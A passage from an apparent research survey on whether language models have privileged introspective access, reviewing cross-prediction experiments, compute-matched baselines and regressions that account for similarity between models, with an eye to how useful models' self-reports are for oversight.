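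Zeng and colleagues use a dummy predictor as their baseline, which uses only how often each answer occurs overall and ignores the prompt. A self-report that beats this baseline contains some information about the case at hand. They note that this information may come from general knowledge of language models, and they do not claim to test for privileged access. In one of their tasks, the model must predict its entire output, which can never take less compute than running it because the prediction is as long as the output.

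A self-report can save more computation when the model reasons before answering. A one-word decision may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the first few tokens don't reveal it. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict the outcome of their own reasoning. They generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, and kept the 196 on which three AI judges disagreed most. The target model reasoned through each dilemma ten times, each time ending with a probability for each option. In a separate prompt, it had to predict those probabilities without reasoning.

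Naphade and colleagues compared the predictions with the target's "gut" answers, the probabilities it gave when told to answer the dilemma immediately. These answers are a good outside baseline because they come from the target without its reasoning, and they take slightly less compute than the predictions because the prompt is shorter. For GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer than the gut answers to the probabilities the model reached after reasoning.

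That result is the best evidence here of a self-report beating a low-compute run of the target, but the predictions could have won just by being less extreme than the gut answers. Naphade and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose the target ends its reasoning at 70% for option A. A gut answer of 99% for A picks the same option but has a divergence of 0.78, while a prediction of 50%, which contains no information about the dilemma, has a divergence of only 0.08. Comparing the predictions with a constant 50%, or with gut answers adjusted for overconfidence, would test this explanation.

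Naphade and colleagues looked for a mechanism in a different model, Qwen3-32B. When asked to predict its conclusion, the model spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. The researchers suspect this leads to a broader analysis. If so, the prompt may simply produce a better quick answer, and a third party could try to get the same benefit by telling the target to weigh every consideration and answer immediately.

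### Testing for access when running is easy

Binder and colleagues could reply that they wanted to detect access to the model's own states, not to save computation. They say that their tasks have no practical use. Researchers have to start with behaviour that anyone can check, in the hope that a model trained on such questions will also answer ones that are hard to check. Their definition of introspection sets no limit on the other model's computation, so by their standard it doesn't matter how much computation it takes to run the target.

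This is a fair defence of the experiment. Studying an ability first where the answers are known is reasonable, and a model that uses information about itself that another model could not learn from examples is doing something interesting. Jack Lindsey takes roughly this view of the self-prediction results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He thinks that models have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but that these experiments do not show any explicit awareness of how they process information. For an overseer, however, the value of the result depends on whether the ability extends to questions that can't be answered with little compute by running the model.

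So far, the gains from training models to predict their own behaviour have not extended far beyond tasks like those they practised. After training, Binder and colleagues' GPT-4o improved from 0.26 to 0.41 at predicting its own next tokens, which is close to what it had practised, but it did not improve consistently on other tests of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four newer models with 30,000 examples each. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the models barely improved at describing how their behaviour varied across situations. The correlation between Llama's descriptions and its behaviour went from 0.18 to 0.19, and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.20.

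Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis that fits well with self-simulation. They propose that the forward pass for a single prompt already contains information about the response, so training only has to connect that information to the answer, while a tendency across many situations isn't present in any one pass. They did not test this directly, but suggest using probes to do so.

### Situations that nobody can run

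Sometimes running the target isn't an option. A developer might want to know what a model would do if it controlled a power grid or worked with other agents for months. Blandfort and Pawar point out that long interactions with tools and several parties are expensive to construct and hard to measure faithfully. Asking the model what it would do requires only a short description of the situation.

Song and colleagues' definition limits only computation, so the danger of running the target model in the power grid case does not rule out that run as a baseline. This is acceptable for a claim about the model itself, because the risk to the grid has no bearing on what the model knows. For oversight, the experimenter should exclude runs that the overseer could not safely carry out and compare the self-report with the safe ones, such as a run in a mock-up of the situation.

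Detecting rare behaviour by running the model can take a lot of computation. If a model does something once in 10,000 responses, a third party needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 500 tokens per response, that is 15 million tokens, compared with a few dozen for asking the model about the behaviour. Some rare behaviours take much less computation to check. For example, to find how likely the model is to start its reply with a particular sentence, a third party with access to output probabilities can feed it that sentence and multiply the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, which takes only one pass.

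Nobody can check a self-report about a situation that nobody can run. Experimenters can instead choose situations that they can run, at some expense, and forbid the third party to run them. Blandfort and Pawar's results from short descriptions are close to such a test. Asking the models took little compute, but their predictions about themselves gave almost no information about their behaviour, correlating with it at only +0.04, while their predictions about AI agents in general reached +0.16.

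### The temperature studies

Running a model shows its behaviour directly, but an internal setting such as the sampling temperature has to be inferred from that behaviour. In June 2025, Song and colleagues ran two studies to test whether models have any advantage in making this inference about themselves. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the older Gemini models that Comșa and Shanahan had used were no longer available.

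In the first study, each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). Song and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and ran each prompt three times at each setting, which gave 567 responses per model.

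The models nearly always answered HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the temperature was. The subject mattered less, but three of the four models answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models seem to have based their answers on how creative the sentence was, which in this study depended heavily on what the user had asked for. In Comșa and Shanahan's study, the prompt left the style open, so a strange sentence was better evidence of a high temperature.

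In their second study, Song and colleagues added outside judges. They gave all four models, now running at temperature 0, the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and of 1.5 or above, along with the style and subject of each prompt. Each model judged whether each sentence had been written at a high or low temperature. This gave three conditions. In self-reflection, a model judged the sentence in the same response in which it wrote it. In within-model prediction, the same model judged the sentence in a new conversation, and in across-model prediction, a different model judged it.

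Self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction, and models were no better at judging their own sentences in a new conversation than at judging other models' sentences. Accuracy was no better than chance throughout, partly because the same prompts appeared equally often at low and high temperatures, so a judge that goes by the requested style will be right half the time.

A tie at chance shows that the self-reports had no advantage over the outsiders, not that the outsiders were good at the task. The comparison within one model nearly matches compute, because both conditions use the same number of parameters and involve a short prompt, one sentence and a paragraph of analysis. Song and colleagues did not count operations, however. In the comparisons across models, the models' sizes are unknown.

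A better third party would run the target again. Suppose that, for some prompt, the only two plausible next tokens score 2 and 0. The target picks the higher-scoring token about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and about 79% of the time at 1.5. A hundred one-token samples would clearly distinguish the two temperatures. With caching, they need little more computation than one forward pass, because the network computes the scores once and the software only repeats the random choice. The third party would first have to find a suitable prompt and learn its scores, but only once, and it would not need to know the current temperature. Song and colleagues did not include this baseline, and their models' self-reports failed even without it. A future model that judges its own temperature better than other readers do would still have to beat this baseline.

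## Training a different model to predict the target

A third party can study records of the target's past behaviour instead of running the target on each new question. In cross-prediction, researchers train or prompt a second model to predict the target's behaviour, then compare its predictions with the target's own. If both models learned from the same examples and the target still predicts itself better, the examples alone can't explain the difference.

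### The procedure

Binder and colleagues designed what is now the standard version of this test. They first run the target at temperature 0 on thousands of short prompts and record its outputs. For example, when prompted to give the next country in the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", the target might output "Togo".

They then turn each record into a question about a property of the output. In the example, the question quotes the prompt and asks for the second character of the response, which is "o". Another question might ask whether the answer would favour making money. Asking for the output itself would be a poor test, because the target could answer correctly by ignoring the question and responding to the prompt as usual.

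Next, they fine-tune the target on about 30,000 of these questions, with the correct answers. This training slightly changes the target's behavior, so they take the outsider's examples from the trained target. That gives the outsider a small advantage, since both models will have to predict the trained target's outputs. The outsider gets the same number of examples, with the same mix of tasks and properties.

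Both models then answer questions about tasks that neither saw in training. Binder and colleagues trained on Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries and colours, dilemmas about wealth and power, and science questions. They tested on story sentences, sequences of animals and words, dilemmas about short-term gain and self-preservation, and MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. The properties stayed the same, so a model that had practised giving the second character of a country's name now had to do it for an animal's. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing first, because otherwise the target could write out its response and read the property off it.

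Finally, the researchers swap the two models' roles and repeat the experiment. In the first run, the target might beat the outsider just because it is more capable. If each model predicts itself better than the other predicts it, general ability can't be the whole explanation.

### Llama and GPT-4o

The table gives the accuracies that Binder and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the unseen tasks.

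| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama's lead in predicting itself is 16.7 points, and GPT-4o's is 12.8. Averaging the two gaps cancels out differences in ability, under a simple assumption. Suppose that the accuracy of model $i$ at predicting model $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = s_i + t_j + b_{ij},$$

where $s_i$ is the predictor's skill, $t_j$ is how easy the target is to predict, and $b_{ij}$ is a bonus $b$ that applies only when the two are the same model. Then

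$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{11} - A_{21}) + (A_{22} - A_{12})\right],$$

which comes to about 15 points for this pair.

GPT-4 had a similar advantage, predicting its own behavior with 48.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted GPT-4's behavior with 34.9%. GPT-3.5's lead was only 0.8 points, and it had no lead on the kinds of task used in training. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 is too weak to work out its response and extract a property from it in a single step.

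Binder and colleagues also compared each model's self-reports with the rule of always giving the most common answer, and counted self-reports that were no more accurate as failures. Before training, only GPT-4o beat this rule, and only slightly. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% and Llama's from 26.4% to 48.5%. But part of this rise probably came from fewer refusals. Untrained models refused about half of the questions about hypothetical responses, and each refusal counted as an error. Trained models rarely refused, so refusals hardly affect the comparison between the target and the outsider.

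Binder and colleagues checked several other explanations of the self-advantage, including that the outside model needed more examples. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at 35.2%, after about 10,000 examples. That is a little higher than its score in the main experiment, and it reduces Llama's lead from 16.7 points to 13.3. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 levelled off at 36.2%, after about 20,000 examples.

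The wording of the questions could also have put the outsider at a disadvantage. The training prompts asked GPT-4o what "you" would answer, although the correct answers came from another model. Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model" and trained GPT-4o again to predict GPT-4. Its accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with GPT-4's 48.6% when predicting itself. They tested this on one pair of models, but the change was so small that the wording is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap.

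The target may already have known things about itself from its earlier training, which is harder to rule out. Binder and colleagues reply that the models predicted themselves poorly before self-prediction training, but the refusals make those early scores misleadingly low. They also found that even before this training, Llama and GPT-4o gave predictions that matched their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. Self-prediction training may therefore have brought out information the models already had. A better reply is that training improved self-prediction much more than cross-prediction, although a target that already had the information might learn faster.

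### What the comparison held equal

Binder and colleagues matched the number and composition of the training examples, but they could not match operations because OpenAI doesn't disclose how large its models are or how its fine-tuning service works.

The swap partly makes up for this. Both predictors read almost the same text and gave a very short answer, so the model with more active parameters used more computation per question. Whether that was GPT-4o or Llama, it still predicted the other model less accurately than the other model predicted itself. So extra computation when answering can't explain both self-advantages, although only someone who knows GPT-4o's size could say which one it might explain. The argument doesn't cover computation used in training, where the methods may have differed.

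Binder and colleagues also did not match pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. Llama's pretraining shaped everything it does, but GPT-4o was trained on only 30,000 examples of the resulting behavior. Under their definition of introspection, the outsider should have all of the target's training data. But an outsider trained on all of Llama's pretraining data would be close to a second Llama. The definition is therefore difficult to apply in full, and the size of the self-advantage depends on how different the outsider is from the target.

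The definition also requires the outsider to be stronger than the target. GPT-4o predicting Llama meets this requirement, but Llama predicting GPT-4o does not, so that half of the experiment is better seen as a control for ability.

The result still doesn't count as privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition, because the outputs are short enough that running the target is a more accurate way to predict them than asking it. Even the best self-predictions were right only about half the time.

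### Calibration and changed behaviour

Two further experiments make it less likely that the targets were only repeating patterns from their training examples. Binder and colleagues first tested whether the predictions reflected how much a model's output varies. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated predictor would give "a" a probability of 70%.

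The researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 1,000 unseen prompts at a temperature of 1 and measured the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities. For Llama, on the second character of animal names, the gap was 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. With cross-prediction, where a different model was trained to predict the target, the gap was 21.3, so that training had barely helped. The training examples gave only one output for each prompt, at temperature 0, so they did not show how likely the alternatives were. The target seems to have used its own probabilities to estimate this.

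This advantage varied with the property being predicted. GPT-4o had it on all four properties that Binder and colleagues examined. Llama had a clear advantage in predicting the first word and the second character of its output, but not its ethical stance or its choice among options.

In the other experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the target by taking a GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new examples contained no questions about properties. They then tested GPT-4o on unseen prompts for which its output had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on remembered facts about the old GPT-4o, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

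The result was strongest for the question of ethical stance, where Binder and colleagues found 76.0% agreement with the new behaviour and 24.0% with the old. Because the question has only two answers and the correct one had changed, these figures must add up to 100%, and the 76.0% should be compared with 50%. For the third character of the output, the figures were only 24.9% and 18.3%. GPT-4 gave similar results to GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

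This experiment did not include an outsider. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way on unseen prompts. They could have tested this plausible claim by taking an outsider that had learned to predict the old GPT-4o and training it on the same 1,000 Claude responses. Claude would also have been a useful outsider. GPT-4o had just learned to imitate it, so Claude's predictions of its own responses might have fitted the new GPT-4o quite well.

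The models also lost their ability to predict themselves when Binder and colleagues trained them on more than 1,000 Claude responses. Early tests suggested that mixing self-prediction questions into the new training reduces this loss. A developer who trains a model to predict itself should therefore test the ability again after further training.

### Predicting whether a model will back down

The self-advantage disappeared when Binder and colleagues asked whether a model would give in to pressure. They showed Llama a multiple-choice question with Llama's own answer, and asked whether it would change that answer if the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% it could get by always giving the most common answer. But GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy,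 so Llama's score alone was not good evidence of self-knowledge.

They also found no self-advantage in predicting whether a user's stated opinion would influence the target's answers. A trained outsider did as well as the trained target. These results matter more for oversight than those about second characters, because a developer has good reason to ask whether a model tends to give in to users.

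### Counterfactual questions about real conversations

In *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on a much wider range of behaviour. They used counterfactual questions about what a model would have done if its prompt had been different.

To find suitable cases, they ran target models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour and then edited the prompt in different ways to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function "randomNum(max, min)". It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only 1 of 30, so the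 original names had apparently caused the mistake.

Each investigation provides statements such as "renaming the parameters would change whether the model misstates the range". Karvonen and colleagues counted a statement as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. They excluded cases in between. The false statements are not easy to spot, because each describes an edit that the investigating model chose to test.

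Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge such statements. Each model learned about itself in one run and about the other in a separate run, with 23,944 examples per run. The predictors read the target's conversation, including its response, and answered Yes or No. They were tested on 1,497 new statements about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

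Karvonen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to matching compute among the trained cross-prediction experiments discussed here. They did not count operations, but they matched the data and all the training settings. Both models also have about 8 billion parameters, read the same text and gave a one-word answer, so they must have used similar amounts of computation in training and in answering.

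Self-reports could also have been more useful here than in Binder and colleagues' main experiment. Reading a whole conversation and answering Yes or No takes roughly as much computation as one run on the edited prompt, but Karvonen and colleagues used 30 runs for each test measurement. A model with privileged access could therefore have saved most of that computation.

Training taught the models a lot about the targets. All four trained predictors matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, although Opus had only read the conversations and had no training on either target. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a far larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on statements about itself. Its AUC was within 0.03 of Opus's on statements from new investigations, so it did not clearly beat even an untrained outsider. This result doesn't rule out a self-advantage in large models, because they did not train another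 model to predict this one.

### Mixed results from a broader benchmark

Zeng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their benchmark of nine tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train models on "flip-rate" questions, which ask how likely a given change to a prompt is to alter the model's answer. They call the score "skill" and define it as the improvement over their dummy predictor.

The researchers found no consistent self-advantage for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but they point out that this is hard to interpret because Llama was a much weaker predictor before training. Its average skill over the benchmark was then −0.007, compared with +0.108 for Qwen.

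A large difference in ability can hide a self-advantage. Suppose that general skill gives Qwen a score of 0.12 and Llama 0.05, and that any model gets a bonus of 0.03 for predicting itself. Qwen would score 0.12 on Llama's behaviour and Llama only 0.08, even though Llama has the bonus. The average of the two gaps would recover the bonus. An overseer would still get better predictions of Llama from Qwen, so the hidden bonus is of scientific interest but has little practical value.

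Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Qwen scored 0.129 on its own behaviour, and GPT-OSS scored 0.067 on Qwen's. GPT-OSS scored 0.125 on its own behaviour, and Qwen scored 0.085 on GPT-OSS's. The average gap is 0.051.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Zeng and colleagues label the four figures as skill on flip-rate questions, but the two self-prediction figures are identical to the nine-task averages of the models trained on flip-rate questions. On flip-rate questions alone, those models scored −0.025 and +0.006, about the same as the dummy predictor.

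More than 90% of each average comes from two tasks. In one, the model predicts its entire output, and in the other, it proposes an edit that would change its answer. If the cross-prediction figures are averages too, the self-advantage may come largely from predicting entire outputs. A model can do that by answering the prompt as usual, a shortcut that Binder and colleagues avoided by asking about properties of the output.

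Differences in formatting also make comparisons between models less reliable. An answer in the wrong format scores zero, and training taught the models to use the right format. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 88% of Qwen's improvement from training on all the tasks, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's. They attribute the rest to the models giving more answers that the scoring software could read. The comparisons also do not match compute, because the models write out reasoning of varying length before they answer.

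### Prompting the outsider instead of training it

Researchers can also give an outsider evidence about the target in a prompt, without fine-tuning. Blandfort and Pawar put a record of each model's measured behaviour into a prompt and asked the model to predict how it would behave in other tests. They gave the same record to a single outsider, Claude Sonnet 4. The models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at +0.19, and Claude's predictions correlated at +0.28. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.02 to 0.19 in Claude's favour.

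The models did not benefit more from reading their own record than from reading another model's. This suggests that they used the record like any other evidence, without adding anything from their own internal states.

Blandfort and Pawar matched the information available to the target and the outside model, but not the sizes of the models. Claude may have outperformed the target because it is better at interpreting this kind of data. The result still shows that the self-reports added nothing an overseer couldn't get from a capable outsider, but it leaves open whether the outsider needed more computation.

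### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once, but a few pairs of results hold most conditions fixed. In the clearest pair, from Binder and colleagues, the two models and the training procedure stayed the same. Llama led GPT-4o by 16.7 points on the main questions but trailed it by 2 points on whether Llama would back down, so the type of question must matter.

Model size alone can't explain the conflict either. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues found a self-advantage with the same two 8-billion-parameter models when the questions were about hints planted in the prompt. The self-advantage may still grow with general ability, as GPT-3.5's poor results suggest.

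The question matters partly because the target could not rely on self-simulation. A single forward pass does not contain two complete responses, one to the original prompt and one to an edited version, just as it does not contain the long responses that models failed to predict. The target would have to use general knowledge of how models behave, which an outsider can also have.

This explanation fits the "Are you sure?" results less well. A model's first few words after a challenge often show whether it will back down, so self-simulation should have helped Llama there.

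Whether the outsider could see the target's response may explain those results better. In Binder and colleagues' main experiment, the outsider had to predict what the target would say from the prompt alone. In the "Are you sure?" test and in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, it could read the target's response. An outsider that recognises a wrong or poorly supported answer can guess that the target will change it under pressure. Researchers could test this explanation by hiding the response from both predictors and checking whether a self-advantage returns.

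Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the amount of training may matter. Any predictor first has to learn how the target generally behaves, and only then could the target benefit from information the outsider lacks. A few thousand examples may be enough to learn this for narrow questions about hints, but 23,944 may be too few for thousands of unrelated behaviours. Zeng and colleagues used even fewer, between 1,088 and 1,275 per task for Llama. If this explanation is right, the target's accuracy should come to exceed the outsider's as both get more data. Binder and colleagues measured how the outsider's accuracy changed with more examples, and measuring this for both predictors would test the explanation.

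Training could also have harmed the self-predictions by changing Qwen's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues took the correct answers from the original Qwen, so the trained Qwen was predicting a slightly different model. To check whether this mattered, they trained another version with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty kept its behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions did not improve, so the change in behaviour is probably not why the self-advantage was missing.

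They also consider the possibility that privileged access is fragile, appearing with some models and tasks but not others. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) adds to the negative results, reporting that models have no consistent advantage in predicting whether their own answers will be correct. A fragile effect would be of limited use to an overseer, who would have to train an outside model for each new type of question to find out whether the target's self-reports were worth having.

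The choice of outsider may account for much of the target's remaining lead. Binder and colleagues deliberately chose models that behave differently from each other. An outsider that behaves much like the target can predict the target by working out what it would do itself, which shrinks the target's lead even if the target's access to its own states is unchanged.

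## Allowing for similarity between models

A model can predict itself better than an outsider can, even without access to its own workings, because nothing else resembles it as closely. Suppose one model learned mostly from British text and another mostly from American text. The British model gives a high probability to "at the weekend", and when asked whether "at the weekend" or "on the weekend" is better English, it picks the first. Its answer matches its own probabilities better than the American model's answer does. But the British model may have answered from what British writers say about good usage, without using its probabilities. A second model trained on the same British text would give the same answer, and would predict the first model just as well.

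Binder and colleagues deliberately chose dissimilar outsiders, so their comparison can't separate this kind of likeness from access. Experimenters can separate the two by adding outsiders that closely resemble the target. The closest is usually a model trained on the same data with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance details of training such as the order of the texts. The next closest pair is a base model, which only continues text, and its instruction-tuned version, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Models of other sizes from the same family are less similar, and unrelated models are the least similar.

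### A regression with a same-model term

With enough pairs of models, a regression can estimate how much of the self-advantage similarity explains. Let $r_{AB}$ measure how well model A's reports predict model B's behaviour, and let $s_{AB}$ measure how similarly the two models behave, with a model's similarity to itself equal to 1. The experimenter fits

$$r_{AB} = \alpha + \beta s_{AB} + \gamma D_{AB},$$

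where $D_{AB}$ is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. The number $\gamma$ is the same-model effect, the part of the self-advantage that similarity doesn't account for.

The table gives invented results for one model, A, in two imaginary cases.

| Model that A predicts | Similarity to A | $r_{AB}$, likeness only | $r_{AB}$, with a same-model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
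| Same family | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Different seed | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| A itself | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In both cases, the four other models lie on the line $0.10 + 0.20s$, which reaches 0.30 at a similarity of 1. If A predicts itself at 0.30, $\gamma$ is zero, even though A leads an unrelated model by 0.12. If A predicts itself at 0.38, $\gamma$ is 0.08.

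Close relatives matter because the regression has to extend the line to a similarity of 1. Suppose the true relationship is a curve, $0.10 + 0.20s^2$, and the experimenter has only the two most distant models. A straight line through those two points reaches 0.25 at a similarity of 1, while A actually scores 0.30, so the experimenter would infer a same-model effect of 0.05 that doesn't exist. Including a model with a different seed, which would score 0.28, would show that the relationship is curved.

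### Grammar and word prediction

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran a regression of this kind on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They checked whether a model's answers to questions about language matched the probabilities it gave to the same language, without training the models to describe themselves. All three researchers also helped write the definition of introspection based on equal computation.

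One of their examples pairs "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" with the same sentence using "is". A model's direct preference for sentence $S_1$ over $S_2$ is

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

For the prompted preference, the experimenters ask which sentence is better and tell the model to answer 1 or 2. Some models favour one of the numbers regardless of the question, so the experimenters ask twice. Prompt $p_1$ lists $S_1$ first and prompt $p_2$ lists it second, and the prompted preference is the average:

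$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log \tfrac{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_1)} + \log \tfrac{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_2)}\Big].$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between A's prompted preferences and B's direct preferences across sentence pairs. The similarity $s_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, so it doesn't depend on how well either model answers questions.

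Song and colleagues started with 1,048 sentence pairs from a standard grammar test and a linguistics journal. They analysed the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a model can't show special access to itself where every model gives the same answer. For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues instead removed unstable cases, such as a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit, because no reader could have predicted them. A target model might predict these changes in itself better than an outside model could, so the filter could hide an advantage in self-prediction, but their main conclusions were the same without it.

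The models judged grammar well by both methods, but their prompted and direct preferences agreed only weakly. On the 294 pairs, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. More similar models predicted each other better, with a $\beta$ of 0.10, but there was no same-model effect. Song and colleagues used a separate term to compare each kind of other model with self-prediction, so a same-model effect would have made those terms negative. Instead, they were 0.004 for a different seed, 0.02 for base and instruction-tuned versions, and 0.05 for both the same family and unrelated models. Only the two 0.05 terms differed significantly from zero.

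The grammar task might require unusually sophisticated self-knowledge, so the researchers repeated the test with a simpler one. They used four sets of 1,000 unfinished texts, each with two possible last words. One news item reads "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their", followed by "base" or "untrained". Two sets came from Wikipedia and recent news, where one word is clearly right, so all good models should agree. The other two contained nonsense sentences and random strings of words. These have no right answer to agree on, so a match between a model's answers and its probabilities would be better evidence of access. The researchers found no same-model effect in any of the four sets.

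The closest comparison used OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, whose developers had trained versions on the same data in different orders. Across the two versions of the grammar test and the four word sets, the average correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. Being the same model changed them by between −0.011 and +0.008, and none of these changes was significant. Song and colleagues did not count operations, but OLMo 2 versions of the same size use the same amount of computation on the same prompt, so comparisons between them are compute-matched.

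One weakness is that only three of the eight grammar prompts asked what the model would produce, with questions such as "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" The others asked about English, and a model that answers those from its knowledge of English isn't failing at self-knowledge. The main analysis averaged over all eight prompts, which could hide a small effect in the three about the model.

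### What the same-model term can miss

A model that reads its own probabilities perfectly would show no same-model effect in this regression. Its prompted preferences would equal its direct preferences, so its reports would correlate with another model's behaviour exactly as much as its own behaviour does. Then $r_{AB} = s_{AB}$ for every pair, including the model with itself, and $\gamma$ is zero. If random noise makes the reading less accurate, so that the model's reports correlate with its own behaviour at some lower value $\rho$, we get

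$$r_{AB} = \rho\, s_{AB},$$

and $\gamma$ is still zero. The term becomes positive only if the reports track what is peculiar to a model more closely than what it shares with its relatives.

This equation provides another test. If a model were reading its own probabilities, its reports should predict its own preferences much better than those of dissimilar models. Calculating from the published coefficients for the 294 grammar pairs, a model's reports had an average correlation of about 0.135 with its own direct preferences and 0.105 with those of unrelated models. The direct preferences of unrelated models correlated with each other at only about 0.2, so if the reports were noisy readings of a model's own probabilities, their correlation with unrelated models' preferences would have been about 0.2 × 0.135, or 0.03. Most of the correlation between the models' reports and their probabilities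 therefore came from knowledge of English that unrelated models share. This supports Song and colleagues' conclusion better than the missing same-model effect does.

Under the equation, the expected gap between a model predicting itself and predicting a near-identical sibling is $\rho(1 - s)$. With $\rho = 0.15$ and $s = 0.95$, the gap is less than 0.01, too small for most experiments to detect. A tie with a sibling is therefore weak evidence about how a model produces its reports. It does count against privileged access under the equal-compute definition, because a third party could learn just as much by asking the sibling.

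The most similar outsider possible is an exact copy of the target. If the experimenter lets the third party put the same question to a copy, it will always tie with the target, which makes privileged access impossible by construction. The experimenter therefore has to say which related models count as outsiders, and reporting the result for each is more informative than giving a single verdict. The evidence for privileged access is weak if the target beats only an unrelated model and much stronger if it beats a near-identical one.

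### Explaining a model's internal features

Including closely related models changed the results again when Li and colleagues trained models to explain Llama-3.1-8B's internals. Other researchers had used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each hidden state into a small number of directions, called features, that tend to be active on recognisable kinds of text. A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for instance, might be labelled "city names". Li and colleagues inserted a feature's vector into an explainer model's prompt in place of a word, asked what it meant, and trained the explainer to produce the label. Another language model then scored explanations of features left out of training by how well they matched the labels.

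The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed fixed, and the explainers included a fine-tuned copy of it. The table gives the explainers' scores out of 100. Whole hidden states have no labels, so their score is based on how well a description predicts where in a text the vector is active. Similarity is the correlation between the two models' patterns of feature activation.

| Explainer | Similarity to target | Unseen features | Whole hidden states |
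|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (self) | 100% | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.7% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned start | 54.3% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random start | not given | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B has a self-advantage of 5.9 points over Qwen3-8B on unseen features. It has no self-advantage over the previous version of Llama or its own instruction-tuned version, which both do slightly better, though not significantly. All three Llama models have 8 billion parameters and had the same training examples, so they used similar amounts of computation.

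With Gemma-2-9B as the target, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, and an unrelated model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 34.5. An experimenter who compared the target only with Llama-3.1-8B would have reported a self-advantage of 9 points, even though the instruction-tuned version beat the target by almost 14. Li and colleagues suggest that the abilities gained from instruction tuning mattered more here than a slight loss of similarity.

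### The interface handicap

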